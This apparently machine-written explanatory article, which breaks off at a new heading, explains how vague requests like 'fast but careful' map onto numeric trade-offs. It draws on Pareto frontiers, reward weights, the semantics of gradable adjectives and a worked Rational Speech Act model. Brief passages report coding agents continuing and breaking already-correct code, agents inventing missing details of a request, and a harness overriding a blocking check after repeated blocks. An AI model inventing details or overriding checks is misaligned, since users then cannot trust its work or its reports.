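# Translating vague verbal preferences such as "fast but careful" into quantitative agent trade-offs

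## What "fast but careful" leaves an agent to decide

People usually say how they want a job done in a few vague words, such as "quickly", "carefully" or "not too expensive". An agent (here, a robot or program that acts on someone's behalf) needs more than these words to act. Whenever going faster means more mistakes, it has to decide how much accuracy to give up for speed, which is a quantity even if nobody writes it down. Linguists study what such words mean, decision analysts study how people state trade-offs, and psychologists study how people follow instructions to be both quick and accurate. Builders of AI agents now have to combine this work.

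A nurse tells a hospital robot to bring a full tray of drinks down the corridor "fast but careful", and the robot has five ways to do it.

| Option | Time | Chance of a spill | Best if avoiding one spill is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 s | 8% | less than 500 s |
| B | 80 s | 4% | 500 to 1,500 s |
| C | 110 s | 2% | 1,500 to 5,000 s |
| D | 160 s | 1% | 5,000 to 16,000 s |
| E | 240 s | 0.5% | more than 16,000 s |

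### From the tray to an exchange rate

The nurse wants to keep two quantities low, time and spill risk, which are the *objectives*. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) uses this definition for a truck that has to balance safety, time and energy. If the robot had a sixth option that took 120 seconds with a 3% chance of a spill, C would dominate it, and nobody who cared only about time and spills would want it. None of A to E is dominated, because each is slower but safer than the option above it in the table. The options that nothing dominates form the *Pareto frontier*, and moving along it to improve one objective always worsens the other. Better measurements of the corridor or the motors would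 not help the robot pick among the five.

What it lacks is an *exchange rate*: how much of one objective a person would give up for a unit of another. In this case it is a number k, the seconds that the nurse would accept to avoid one spill. Given k, the robot can compute

cost = seconds + k × chance of a spill

for each option and take the lowest. B beats A when 80 + 0.04k is less than 60 + 0.08k, which happens once k passes 500. Over a hundred trips the arithmetic is easier to see: B takes 2,000 seconds longer than A and spills four trays fewer, so each tray saved costs 500 seconds. The same sum for the other neighbours puts the switch from B to C at 30 / 0.02 = 1,500 seconds per spill, from C to D at 50 / 0.01 = 5,000, and from D to E at 80 / 0.005 = 16,000.

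The nurse might say "fast but careful" whether the tray holds drinks or blood samples. If spilling the drinks means ten minutes of mopping and pouring a fresh round, k is about 600 and the robot should choose B. If losing the blood samples means five hours of new draws and apologies, k is 18,000 and the robot should choose E.

The robot needs only a rough estimate of k. Each middle option is best over a range of k whose top is at least three times its bottom, and choosing an option next to the best one wastes little. For a nurse whose k is 3,000, C takes the equivalent of 170 seconds and B takes 200, so choosing B wastes 30 and choosing A wastes 130.

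In reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error on a numerical score, k appears as a *reward weight*, the number that multiplies one objective when the designer adds several into a single score. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, point out that the "cost" of control theory is the "reward" of reinforcement learning with its sign reversed, and that "objective" in optimisation often means the whole score, but here means one part of it. Only the ratio of the weights affects the agent's choice. A weight of 1 per second and 1,500 per spill gives the same behaviour as 10 and 15,000, or as 1 per minute and 25 per spill. A weight of 25 therefore has no meaning without units, and if the designer first rescales the objectives, its meaning also depends on their ranges.

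Much of the technical literature starts with preferences already expressed as numbers. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a "user preference vector" and searches for good behaviour under it, and the truck paper also treats the preferences as user-defined. This leaves open how the user gets the numbers, and experts who write them down directly do not always do well. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and devised eight checks for their reward functions. One check compares a reward function's indifference points, the odds at which it rates a risky course and a safe one equally, with the risk that people accept. (The switch points in the tray example are also indifference points, such as k = 500, where options A and B tie.) Most of the reward functions, and often all of them, failed the tests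 in the first three checks, including this one.

### Vague, ambiguous and underspecified

The agent has to use the nurse's phrase to place k at least within one of the ranges in the table, but the phrase contains no number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) separates several conditions that people ordinarily call "ambiguous", and adds that one sentence can have many of them at once. "Fast but careful" has at least three of these conditions.

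A word is *vague* if it has no sharp cut-off, which leaves borderline cases that it neither clearly fits nor clearly fails to fit. Suppose 60 seconds is fast, 240 is slow and 110 is borderline. If 110 counts as fast, then surely 111 does too, and repeating this step leads to the conclusion that 240 is fast. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox. Kennedy, in *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics*, observes that the paradox affects the plain form of the adjective but not the comparative, since it is clear whether B is faster than C. Kennedy is less sure that this holds for words that measure several things at once, such as "clever", and "careful" is probably one of those. Roughly where "fast" begins depends on the comparison class, as in "fast for a hospital robot". Vague words still carry information, and most listeners would probably take the nurse to be ruling out E. But there may be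 no exact k for the robot to discover in the phrase.

"Fast but careful" is ambiguous in several ways. "Fast" can refer to the time the trip takes or the speed at which the robot moves, and a robot that moves quickly along a detour may still take a long time to arrive. "Careful" can describe a result (few spills) or a manner (slow turns, frequent checks). Carefulness can also be something to weigh against speed, as the cost formula assumes, or a limit that speed must respect. If the limit were a 2% chance of a spill, the robot would choose C without needing a value for k.

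It is debatable whether each of these pairs is really two meanings. In *Ambiguity Tests and How to Fail Them*, Zwicky and Sadock describe tests that distinguish ambiguity from lack of detail, especially those using constructions that work only if a word keeps the same sense throughout. "The robot was fast, and so was the bolt" is a pun if the bolt is stuck, so "fast" has two meanings there. "The robot was careful, and so was the nurse" sounds normal even if the robot kept its tray level while the nurse double-checked the labels, which suggests that "careful" has one broad meaning.

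A designer has to choose a measure whatever the linguists decide. Of the 19 driving publications that Knox and colleagues reviewed, 13 used rewards for at least some behaviour that only tends to go with good driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty on lane changes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is acting unpredictably.

*Underspecification* means that the speaker has left out something the listener needs. If someone says they are visiting "one of my sisters", none of the words are ambiguous, but the listener still can't tell which city they will be in. Similarly, the nurse hasn't said what is on the tray, who is waiting for it or how long a clean-up takes.

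People leave things out for different reasons. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, distinguish four, and all of them fit the nurse:

- a clear intention, where the nurse has a trade-off in mind and expects the robot to infer it from shared knowledge;
- a latent preference, where the nurse finds out only after the first wet floor how much spills matter;
- delegation, where the nurse trusts the robot's judgement, though not every choice would be acceptable;
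- true indifference, where B and C, say, would do equally well.

A wrong guess is a failure in the first three cases. Under true indifference there is nothing to get wrong.

Wagner and colleagues also offer a way to measure how much information is missing. If the nurse is equally likely to have any of the five options in mind and only that one will do, the instruction must convey log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. If two of the five would do, it must convey about 1.3 bits, and if any would do, it need not convey any. By this measure the gap is small. One remark, such as "a spill costs us half an hour", would close it by setting k to 1,800, and the robot would then take C.

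These problems need different fixes. An agent can clear up an ambiguity by asking a question with two possible answers. When a request is vague, the speaker has no exact k to give, so the sensible aim is a range. The agent can often find a missing fact by looking at the tray. However, *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether AI agents know when not to act, cites earlier work in which agents tended to make up the missing details of a request rather than ask for them.

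### The same choice in software

A coding agent faces the tray problem whenever it decides whether to run another test. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) replayed about 6,000 runs of eight open models on real software issues and scored the unfinished code along the way with tests hidden from the agents. One model, Qwen3.6-27B, issued 18 more commands after its own tests first passed. This extra work made up 42% of the cost of those runs in one scaffold (the program that passes commands and results between the model and the computer) and 66% in another, SWE-agent.

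Some of the work done after the tests first passed was useful. In SWE-agent, stopping at the first pass would have saved 59.9% of the cost but lowered the share of issues solved by 5.4 percentage points. Waiting until the tests had passed twice on the same code would have saved 54.2% and lowered the share by 2.8 points. Yang and colleagues write the value of a solved issue as λ, which plays the same role as k. They measure it in tokens, the chunks of text by which providers charge for language models. Waiting for one more pass is worthwhile when λ exceeds the extra cost divided by the extra share of issues solved, the same calculation as in the tray example. In SWE-agent, the values of λ above which another pass became worthwhile, up to the fourth, lay between 0.8 and 8.4 million tokens. It was best to stop at the first pass when a solved issue was worth 300,000 tokens or less, and at the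 fourth or fifth when it was worth ten million. These figures describe the recorded runs and may not carry over to new ones.

For a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later edits broke more code than they repaired. Stopping at the first pass would have cut the cost by 19% and solved slightly more issues, so no exchange rate between cost and issues solved could have justified continuing. An agent should therefore check whether extra care improves results before asking how careful the user wants it to be. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) also reports that, in attempts where agents wrote new test files, they ran them an average of 6.45 times for issues they failed to solve and 4.82 times for issues they solved. Hard issues may prompt more testing, but the number of test runs is a poor measure of care.

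Where testing does help, stronger tests cost much more. *TestSuiteBench* (2026), which asks agents to write tests from a specification, found a roughly logarithmic relation between cost and test strength, so each equal gain in strength multiplies the cost. Claude Opus 5 wrote the strongest tests, scoring 55.5% for catching faults, at $10.56 and 37 minutes per task.

Yang and colleagues report cost and success separately and leave λ to the reader. An agent at work can't leave λ open, because it makes some trade-off by default. When Yang and colleagues asked the agent at its first passing test whether to submit, it agreed in only 6–7% of 439 cases, although the code was already correct in most of the cases where it carried on. Some teams write the trade-off down as a rule. The instructions for coding agents in one software project at the Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss research centre, forbid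 running the whole test suite except after a "genuinely sweeping change", because it takes far too long and a server runs it later anyway. The second reason concerns k, since a missed fault does less harm if another check is going to catch it.

Other settings are single numbers. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (Tabach, 2026) describes the general problem of turning vague words into precise actions, such as the numeric argument of a tool call, the structured command a language model uses to operate other software. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, the company's coding agent Claude Code runs each command under a time limit, which is two minutes by default, and the model can set it as high as ten. The user never sets the limit for a particular command, so when they ask for something to be checked "quickly but properly", the model picks the number. If the limit is too short, a slow test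 usually moves to the background unfinished, and if it is too long, a stuck command delays the rest of the work.

With validation, by contrast, the user can choose how strict to be. Anthropic's *Best practices* advises users to give the agent a check it can run, then decide how strictly to enforce it. The mildest option is an instruction in the prompt. The strictest is a script that stops the agent from finishing until the check passes, though Claude Code overrides the script after it blocks the agent eight times in a row.

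To get from the nurse's three words to one row of the table, an agent has to work out what counts as "fast" and "careful", what it can infer from the speaker's choice of those words over others, whether "but" calls for a balance or a limit, and how to turn "important" into an exchange rate. It also has to decide when to ask, when to act on a guess, and when to show its interpretation first. For these decisions, it helps to know how people themselves carry out an order to be quick and accurate, how existing systems turn such words into reward weights, what numbers language models assign to "slightly" or "drastically", where misreadings recur, and how much of the available advice the evidence supports.

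## How "fast" and "careful" get their standards

"Fast" and "careful" are *gradable adjectives*, meaning they can apply to different degrees. One trip down the corridor can be faster or more careful than another, whereas "more extinct" makes little sense. In *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, Kennedy and McNally explain such words in two steps.

In the first step the adjective only measures. "Expensive" pairs a thing with its cost, and "fast" pairs a trip with its speed. Each such value is a *degree*, a point on the adjective's scale. In the second step the sentence compares that degree with a *standard*, the degree that something must reach, in the context, to count as fast. English has no word for this comparison, so Kennedy and McNally assume a silent one, *pos*, which attaches to the plain form of the adjective:

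pos(G)(x) is true if and only if, for some degree d, G(d)(x) and standard(d)(G)(C)

Here G is the adjective and x the thing described. G(d)(x) means that x has degree d, and standard(d)(G)(C) means that d is high enough to count as G among the things in C, the *comparison class*. For the tray robot x is a trip. If all five trips cover the same distance, time can stand in for speed, with a lower time being a higher degree. Suppose the context puts the standard at 100 seconds. The formula then reduces to

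time(x) ≤ 100

and options A (60 s) and B (80 s) are fast, while C (110 s), D (160 s) and E (240 s) are not. Since the nurse is giving an order, the condition settles whether the robot has complied rather than whether a description is true.

"B is faster than C" involves no standard. It compares 80 seconds with 110 directly, so people can agree with it without knowing the context. On this account, all the uncertainty about "fast" comes from *pos*.

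### Vagueness first or degrees first

An older tradition defines the comparative "faster" in terms of the plain form "fast". Morzycki (2013), in *Vagueness, Degrees, and Gradable Predicates*, presents a version that uses no degrees and is close to Ewan Klein's of 1980. "Fast" divides a comparison class into things that are fast, things that are not, and borderline cases in a gap between them. Among all five trips, A is fast, E is not, and C perhaps falls in the gap. "C is faster than D" is true because some way of closing the gap counts C as fast and D as not fast. A consistency rule forbids any way of drawing the line that counts D as fast but not C.

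The two accounts treat small differences differently. If one route takes 110 seconds and another takes 111, the first is faster, but it would be strange to call it "fast compared with the other". Kennedy uses this contrast to argue against the older view, with the example of two children whose heights differ by half a centimetre. On that view, "faster" means that some way of drawing the line between fast and not fast separates the two routes, so it is puzzling that "fast compared with" can't use the same line. The degree account avoids the puzzle because it doesn't define "faster" in terms of the plain form "fast", but it requires the silent *pos*. Kennedy knows of no language in which speakers must pronounce such an element, and regards this as a mystery that defenders of degrees have not solved. In *Vagueness and linguistics*, van Rooij (2011) still treats the plain form as basic, while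 conceding that this view is uncommon.

The degree account is easier for an agent designer to use when a measure already exists, as it does for time. "Careful" has no such measure. A nurse could still watch twenty trips and sort them into careful and careless ones before anyone had a number for carefulness. A designer who then fits a score to those trips is working in Klein's direction, from sorted cases to a score. The two accounts are closer than they look because, as Kennedy notes, theorists can also construct degrees by grouping together things that rank equally.

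### What the trip is compared with

The standard for "expensive" depends on the comparison class, so the same cost can count as cheap or very expensive. Kennedy and McNally illustrate this with the Mars Pathfinder mission, which was cheap for a space mission but very expensive compared with other things called "Pathfinder", which include compasses, mountain bikes and a sport utility vehicle.

The robot can't tell from "fast" alone which class the nurse has in mind. Suppose that a trip counts as fast if it takes at least 20% less time than is typical for its class, and that the typical times are those below.

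| "Fast for ..." | Typical time | Standard | Options that count as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| this robot, with or without a load | 100 s | 80 s | A, B |
| a nurse on foot | 50 s | 40 s | none |
| a full tray, whoever carries it | 150 s | 120 s | A, B, C |

A nurse who is used to walking the corridor may therefore find even option A slow, and a nurse who has just watched a colleague inch along with a full tray may find C quick. "Careful" also needs a class, which need not be the same one. Someone could sensibly want "fast for a robot but careful for a person", but the phrase "fast but careful" doesn't distinguish this from the other combinations.

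The 20% margin stands in for something that linguists have found hard to state. Syrett (2010), in *Meaning and Context in Gradable Adjectives*, describes the standard as something like an average or norm for the class, but Kennedy gives evidence that it can't be quite a plain average. People hesitate to deny that someone slightly shorter than a tall person is also tall, yet they readily deny that someone slightly shorter than a person of above-average height must also be above average. "Tall" therefore has to mean something less exact than "above average", and proposals in the literature include "significantly above average" and having a degree that "stands out".

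An average also depends on which options it includes. The five times in the robot's table average 130 seconds, which would make A, B and C fast. If an engineer adds a sixth route, a ten-minute detour through the basement, the average rises to 208 seconds and D becomes fast too, even though D has not changed and the nurse has probably never heard of the basement route. An agent that takes its comparison class from its own list of options will make this mistake whenever the list contains an absurd one.

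Some requests have no usable comparison class. Graff (2000), in *Shifting Sands*, notes that "blue for a book" sounds odd, even though books are a perfectly good kind, because there is no typical colour for a book. "Fast" may be similar when nobody has done the job before, because the user and the agent have no typical time to start from. The user may be going by how long they can wait.

### Whose interests set the standard

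Graff builds factors like how long the user can wait into the meaning of a word like "fast". On this analysis, "that car is expensive" means that it costs significantly more than is typical. Both the norm that "typical" stands for and what counts as a significant difference from it depend on the situation.

The norm can be an average, but it can also be what someone expects or needs. A hundred bottles of beer in an ordinary refrigerator is a lot because refrigerators seldom hold that much, even if the owner needs more for a party. A supermarket's ordinary stock of milk is a lot because it exceeds what shoppers will need that day. An aunt can truthfully tell a short nephew that he is "so tall" when he has grown more than she expected. The robot's trip could likewise have a typical time of 150 seconds, an expected time of 90 seconds based on yesterday's trip, and a needed time of 200 seconds,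 when the patient has to take a tablet. With the same 20% margin, the typical time makes A, B and C fast, the expected time makes only A fast, and the needed time makes all but E fast.

For Graff, whether a difference is significant depends on people's interests as well as its size. Someone making coffee who spills a few grains from the scoop doesn't replace them, because counting grains would be more trouble than it could be worth. The two amounts of coffee are "the same for present purposes". Similarly, a ten-second delay may not matter for a tray of drinks but matter a good deal for a blood sample that a surgeon is waiting for. If so, "fast" has a stricter standard for the blood, even if the corridor, the robot and the comparison class stay the same.

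This fits how people talk and explains why no dictionary could list the standard, but it leaves the robot with two problems. The first is exactly whose interests count, which Graff calls "a delicate question" and sets aside. The robot can't set it aside, because the nurse wants to get on with the round, the patient is thirsty, and a cleaner will have to mop up any spill. The second is that the method becomes circular. The robot was supposed to learn from the word "fast" how much the nurse cares about time, but on Graff's view it has to know that before it can tell what "fast" requires.

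Feedback is one way out of the circle. Van Rooij observes that someone who already knows that Quiza is 1.45 metres tall can still learn something about the standard for tallness from hearing that she is tall for a Martian. In the same way, if the robot has just taken 110 seconds and the nurse says "that was fast", the robot learns that the standard for trips like this one is no stricter than 110 seconds. Without feedback, it has to infer the standard from what it knows of the situation and from the speaker's choice of words.

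### Why the exact cut-off stays out of reach

Even a robot that knew the class, the norm and the nurse's interests could not derive an exact number of seconds from "fast". The main theories of borderline cases explain this differently. Morzycki presents a view alongside Klein's on which a 110-second trip may fall in a gap where "it was fast" is neither true nor false. The epistemic view, which Morzycki credits to the philosopher Timothy Williamson, holds that there is a precise cut-off but nobody can know it. A heap might need exactly 100,042 grains of sand, for example, but the number depends on how the whole community uses the word, which no speaker can track closely enough to find it.

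Graff also accepts that there is a boundary, but argues that it never falls between the cases one is comparing. Comparing a 110-second trip with a 111-second one draws attention to how alike they are, and two things that are alike for present purposes must fall on the same side of the boundary, so the boundary shifts elsewhere. A teacher can still split a class into two basketball teams by height and truthfully say that the tall children are on one of them, because nobody is thinking about the two children nearest the split.

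If Graff is right, the way an agent asks about a standard affects what it learns. If the robot asks the nurse whether 110 seconds is fast, then 111, then 112, the nurse will say yes each time, and the robot will learn little about the standard. If it asks which of A to E are fast, the nurse can divide them as the teacher divides the class, because neighbouring options are at least 20 seconds apart. The robot doesn't need the exact cut-off for this choice, since any standard from 80 seconds to just under 110 admits only A and B.

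### Words whose scale has an end

Some gradable adjectives depend less on context. Kennedy and McNally call adjectives such as "tall" and "expensive" *relative* because their standard comes from the context, and adjectives such as "full", "straight" and "wet" *absolute* because their standard is an end of their own scale. For example, a straight rod has no bend at all, and a wet table has at least some water on it. The difference comes from the shape of the scale. An open scale has no endpoint to serve as a standard, so its adjectives are always relative. A closed scale has a top, a bottom or both, and most of its adjectives use an end as a standard that stays fixed across contexts, though Kennedy and McNally allow for exceptions.

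Several tests distinguish the two kinds of adjective. "Completely" goes with adjectives whose scale has a top, as in "completely straight", and sounds odd with "tall". (The loose use that means "very", as in "completely intrigued", doesn't count.) Comparisons also differ in what they imply. "Rod A is longer than rod B" doesn't imply anything about whether either rod is long, but "the floor is drier than the countertop" implies that the countertop, strictly speaking, is not dry.

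Kennedy and McNally treat "completely safe" as acceptable and "completely dangerous" as odd, which implies that the scale of safety has a maximum but no minimum. The table extends the tests to other words a user might give an agent. The judgements on "fast", "careful" and "error-free" are informal, and some speakers may judge these words differently.

| Word | With "completely" | If X is more so than Y | Standard |
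|---|---|---|---|
| fast | odd | nothing follows about either | from the context |
| careful | odd, though "completely careless" is fine | nothing follows about either | from the context |
| safe | fine | Y is not strictly safe | no risk |
| clean | fine | Y is not strictly clean | no dirt |
| error-free | fine | Y has at least one error | no errors |

"Careful" behaves like "famous", which Kennedy and McNally place on a scale with a minimum but no maximum. A person can be completely unknown, but a famous person could always be more famous. Similarly, a robot can take no care at all, but a careful robot could always make one more check.

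A listener can therefore take "safe" as a demand for the top of the scale, or something very near it, but the scale for "fast" has no top. The robot's motors have a maximum speed, but a trip at half that speed might be fast by any standard the nurse would recognise. An agent that drives at full speed because someone said "fast" has treated a relative adjective as an absolute one. Changing one word can also move the robot several rows down its table. "Fast but careful" leaves B and C open. Taken strictly, "fast but safe" excludes all five options, since even E has a 0.5% chance of a spill, and a robot that had to pick one anyway would have reason to favour E.

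Siu's *'Absolute' Adjectives in Belief Contexts* describes an experiment that gives some support to the distinction. Syrett and colleagues showed adults two objects of different lengths and asked for "the long one". People handed over the longer one, even when they would have called both objects long, or neither. When asked for "the full one", they balked if both jars were partly filled and accepted the request only when one jar was full and the other about two-thirds full. So people readily moved the standard for "long" to suit the request but would not move the standard for "full" that far. The experimenters acknowledged that people might have accepted a jar that was very nearly full, so the result doesn't show that "full" always means completely full.

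### Both towels are clean, but one is cleaner

Ordinary speech seems to contradict the claim about endpoints. Siu discusses an example from Rotstein and Winter: "Both towels are clean, but the red one is cleaner than the blue one." The sentence sounds fine, but it contradicts itself if "clean" means having no dirt at all, because then nothing can be cleaner than a clean towel.

The usual reply is that people speak loosely. Listeners accept "The theatre is empty tonight" when a handful of people have turned up, and Kennedy and McNally suggest treating such remarks as strictly false but close enough to the truth for the occasion. They draw on Peter Lasersohn's idea of a *pragmatic halo*, the set of meanings that differ from the strict one only in ways that everyone present is willing to ignore. "Clean" would keep its strict meaning, and the blue towel would fit a looser meaning within the halo.

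Siu argues that this reply fails for reports of what someone else believes. In one example, Mary wipes a pig's face with the blue towel and saves the red one for herself. An onlooker who knows that Mary loves animals explains that she believes both towels are clean but the red one is cleaner. The onlooker is attributing a sensible belief to Mary, and can do so without knowing how clean a towel has to be to satisfy her. If "clean" strictly meant spotless, the onlooker would be attributing a contradiction to her and relying on a looser reading to remove it, without knowing how loose that reading had to be. Siu concludes that "clean" means close enough to spotless, where what counts as close enough depends on the context. A kitchen knife and a surgical instrument can then both be clean by different standards.

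Siu's argument is persuasive for "clean", but Kennedy and McNally's tests still identify a real difference, because "close enough to the top" is a different kind of requirement from "well above the usual". For the robot, the two views largely agree in practice. On both, "safe" allows some risk and the situation determines how much, so a 1% risk might be acceptable for drinks but not for blood samples. As in Mary's case, if the nurse says that the manager wants the tray moved safely, the robot has to meet the manager's standard, which the nurse may not know.

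Unlike a vague expression, an *imprecise* one has an exact meaning that somebody can insist on. Morzycki illustrates the difference with a bet. Two reasonable people might bet on whether a stranger is six feet tall. If the stranger turns out to be slightly shorter, they may argue about how strict the bet was, but they know what the strict answer is. Nobody sensible would bet on whether the stranger is tall. "Error-free" is like "six feet tall", so a user who insists on it can enforce it with a program that counts errors. "Fast" and "careful" are like "tall", and no program can check them until somebody supplies a number.

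### The several scales inside "careful"

So far the designer has measured "careful" only by the chance of a spill, but the word covers more. A careful robot might check the labels and scan the corridor, take corners slowly, avoid harm, or keep its actions reversible, for instance by waiting at the door so that a tray for the wrong patient is easy to take back. van Rooij makes a similar point about "clever". Being tall depends on height alone, but someone can do well in some of the respects that matter for cleverness and badly in others, which is a second source of borderline cases. It is natural to call a robot "careful in some respects", but hard to make sense of "fast in some respects" when all it has done is walk down a corridor.

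To tell which of two trips is more careful, the robot needs a way to combine these dimensions. Kennedy describes a proposal by Timothy Grinsell that compares this to a vote in which each dimension ranks the options. Suppose three trips are equally likely to end in a spill but differ in the other respects.

| Trip | Checking | Slowness | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | best | worst | middle |
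| Q | middle | best | worst |
| R | worst | middle | best |

P beats Q on checking and reversibility. Q beats R on checking and slowness. R beats P on slowness and reversibility. If "more careful" means better on most dimensions, then P is more careful than Q, Q than R, and R than P, so no trip is the most careful. A cleverer voting rule would not remove the difficulty entirely, because the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule that works from rankings alone can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions and always produce a consistent order. One of the conditions is that the verdict on P and Q should depend only on how the voters rank those two.

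Grinsell goes further and traces vagueness to this conflict between dimensions. Kennedy doubts that this explains all vagueness, because "tall" has only one dimension and is still vague. The doubt seems right, but it doesn't undermine the comparison with voting. "Careful" has an uncertain standard, and there is also no agreed way to work out how careful a trip was.

There are ways around Arrow's result, but each has a drawback. One is to let a single dimension decide, which in voting theory would make it a dictator. The tray table does this by measuring care by spills alone, so a robot built on it would not count bringing the wrong drinks as careless if nothing spilled. Another is to use amounts instead of rankings. If one extra label check is worth ten seconds of slower movement, the robot can add the dimensions up, but someone has to set these exchange rates between the dimensions of "careful".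 A third is to set only a minimum on every dimension. This matches how people talk, since they often call someone careless for a single bad lapse, however well that person did otherwise. But it gives the robot no way to rank two trips that both meet every minimum.

If one trip is at least as good as another on all of these dimensions and better on at least one, it is more careful however we combine them. As with time and spills, this doesn't settle the harder cases, where each trip is better on some dimensions.

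### Two standards and no exchange rate

Suppose the nurse and the robot have settled everything so far. "Fast" means fast for a full tray, which sets the standard at 120 seconds, and "careful" means a spill chance of at most 4%. A, B and C are fast, and B, C, D and E are careful, so B and C satisfy the nurse's request. If the standard for "careful" were 2%, only C would. If "fast" meant fast for this robot, at 80 seconds, and "careful" still meant 2%, no option would meet both standards, and the robot would have to miss at least one.

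The two standards don't determine which of B and C the robot should prefer, or which standard it should miss when it can't meet both. Grammar is little help either. Kennedy and McNally point out that English allows comparison between two adjectives if they measure the same kind of thing, so a football player can be as wide as he is tall. "As wide as he is punctual" is odd because width and punctuality lie on different scales, as do speed and care. Choosing C over B adds 1,500 seconds for each spill avoided. A nurse could accept or reject that trade-off and mean exactly the same thing by "fast" and "careful" either way.

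## Inferring the standard from the speaker's choice of words

The nurse could have handed over the tray without mentioning speed. If the robot assumes that the nurse had a reason to add "fast", it learns something about the standard from that alone, because under some standards the word would hardly have been worth saying. The linguist Daniel Lassiter and the psychologist Noah Goodman turned this idea into a calculation. They start from the assumption that every gradable adjective has an uncertain standard rather than a built-in one, which Xiang, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Pragmatic reasoning and semantic convention*, describe as arguably the default assumption about meaning. On this view, "safe" differs from "fast" only because of what people know about the world, whereas Kennedy and McNally trace the difference to the shape of each word's scale.

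### A listener who imagines a speaker

The model belongs to the *Rational Speech Act* framework, which treats conversation as people reasoning about each other's reasoning. It defines three imaginary people, each in terms of the one before.

The *literal listener* knows the standard, θ, and takes the word at face value. On hearing that a trip is fast, this listener rules out every trip slower than θ and leaves the relative odds of the rest alone:

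L0(t | "fast", θ) = P(t) / F(θ) if t ≤ θ, and 0 otherwise

Here t is the trip's time, P(t) is the probability of that time before anyone spoke (the *prior*), and F(θ) is the total prior probability of the times that meet the standard.

The *speaker* knows both the time and the standard and decides whether to say "fast" or nothing. Speaking helps if it makes the literal listener more confident of the true time, but it takes effort:

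S1(u | t, θ) ∝ exp(α × [ln L0(t | u, θ) − cost(u)])

In this formula, u is what the speaker says, and ∝ means that the values for the available utterances are scaled to add up to one. The number α, called rationality, measures how reliably the speaker picks the better utterance.

The *pragmatic listener* hears the word, knows neither the time nor the standard, and works backwards to both at once by Bayes' rule:

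L1(t, θ | u) ∝ S1(u | t, θ) × P(t) × P(θ)

Lassiter and Goodman make P(θ) flat, so no standard is more likely than another before the listener hears the word. The standard for "fast" then depends entirely on the prior over times and the speaker's reasons for speaking.

To apply the model to an order, the robot has to treat "fast" as a description of the trip the nurse has in mind. P(t) is then the chance that the nurse had trip t in mind before speaking, which presumably depends on the trips the nurse is used to. Treating an order as a description is an assumption, since the experiments described below all used descriptions such as "It is tall".

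### The five trips worked through

Suppose the prior probabilities of 60, 80, 110, 160 and 240 seconds are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives a mean of 122 seconds. The standard may be any of the five times, and α is 1. The speaker either says "fast", which subtracts ln 2 from their utility, or stays silent, which subtracts nothing. The textbook chapter *Vagueness* also uses silence as the only alternative in its basic model.

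Silence leaves the literal listener with P(t). "Fast" raises this to P(t) / F(θ), and the cost of ln 2 has the effect of halving it. If the trip meets the standard, the speaker therefore says "fast" with probability

1 / (1 + 2F(θ))

and if it doesn't, never. With a standard of 80 seconds, F is 0.3 and the probability is 1 / 1.6 = 0.625. The same formula gives 0.833 for a standard of 60 seconds, 0.417 for 110, 0.357 for 160 and 0.333 for 240.

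The pragmatic listener scores each trip by adding up these probabilities for all the standards the trip meets and multiplying the total by the trip's prior. A 110-second trip meets the standards of 110, 160 and 240, so its score is 0.4 × (0.417 + 0.357 + 0.333) = 0.443. The five scores are 0.257, 0.346, 0.443, 0.138 and 0.033. Dividing each by their sum, 1.217, gives the probability of each trip once the listener has heard the word, shown in the third column of the table. The fourth column shows the corresponding probabilities for the standards. The last two columns repeat the calculation for a more rational speaker, with α at 4.

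| Time | Trip, before "fast" | Trip, α = 1 | Standard, α = 1 | Trip, α = 4 | Standard, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 80 s | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| 110 s | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 160 s | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 240 s | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

When α is 1, the mean time falls from 122 seconds to about 100. The robot should now expect a quicker trip than usual, though 110 seconds is still the single most likely time.

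The model should put the standard somewhere in the middle, because a listener who has just heard "fast" has reason to doubt both extremes. Every trip meets a standard of 240 seconds, so "fast" would be uninformative and a sensible speaker wouldn't bother to say it. With a standard of 60 seconds, the word would be very informative, but the speaker could hardly ever use it because only one trip in ten qualifies.

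This doesn't quite happen with α at 1. The loosest standard is the most probable, because this speaker cares so little about being informative that they say "fast" a third of the time even when it excludes nothing. With α at 4, the chance of saying "fast" becomes 1 / (1 + (2F)⁴), which is 0.89 for a standard of 80 seconds but only 0.06 for 240. The most probable standard is then 80 seconds, with a probability of 0.41, and the mean time falls to 85 seconds. A nurse who adds "fast" to every order out of habit is more like the speaker with the low α, so the robot should change its estimate less on hearing the word.

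The result also depends on what else the nurse could have said. Suppose "as fast as you can" was available, applied only to the 60-second trip, and carried a penalty of ln 4 because it is longer. With α at 1, the probability that the nurse has the 60-second trip in mind falls from 0.21 to 0.12, because a nurse who wanted that trip could have used the more specific phrase.

The same word implies a different number when the prior changes. During visiting hours the corridor is crowded, and the five probabilities might be 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.3 and 0.4, with a mean of about 172 seconds. With α back at 1 and silence again the only alternative, "fast" brings the mean down to about 126 seconds. So a trip that someone calls fast during visiting hours probably takes longer than an ordinary trip at a quiet time, although "fast" means the same thing. *Vagueness* treats "expensive" the same way. Its program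 uses one definition of the word for coffee makers, headphones, laptops, sweaters and watches, but looks up the prices that people thought likely for each product.

### Standards as conventions

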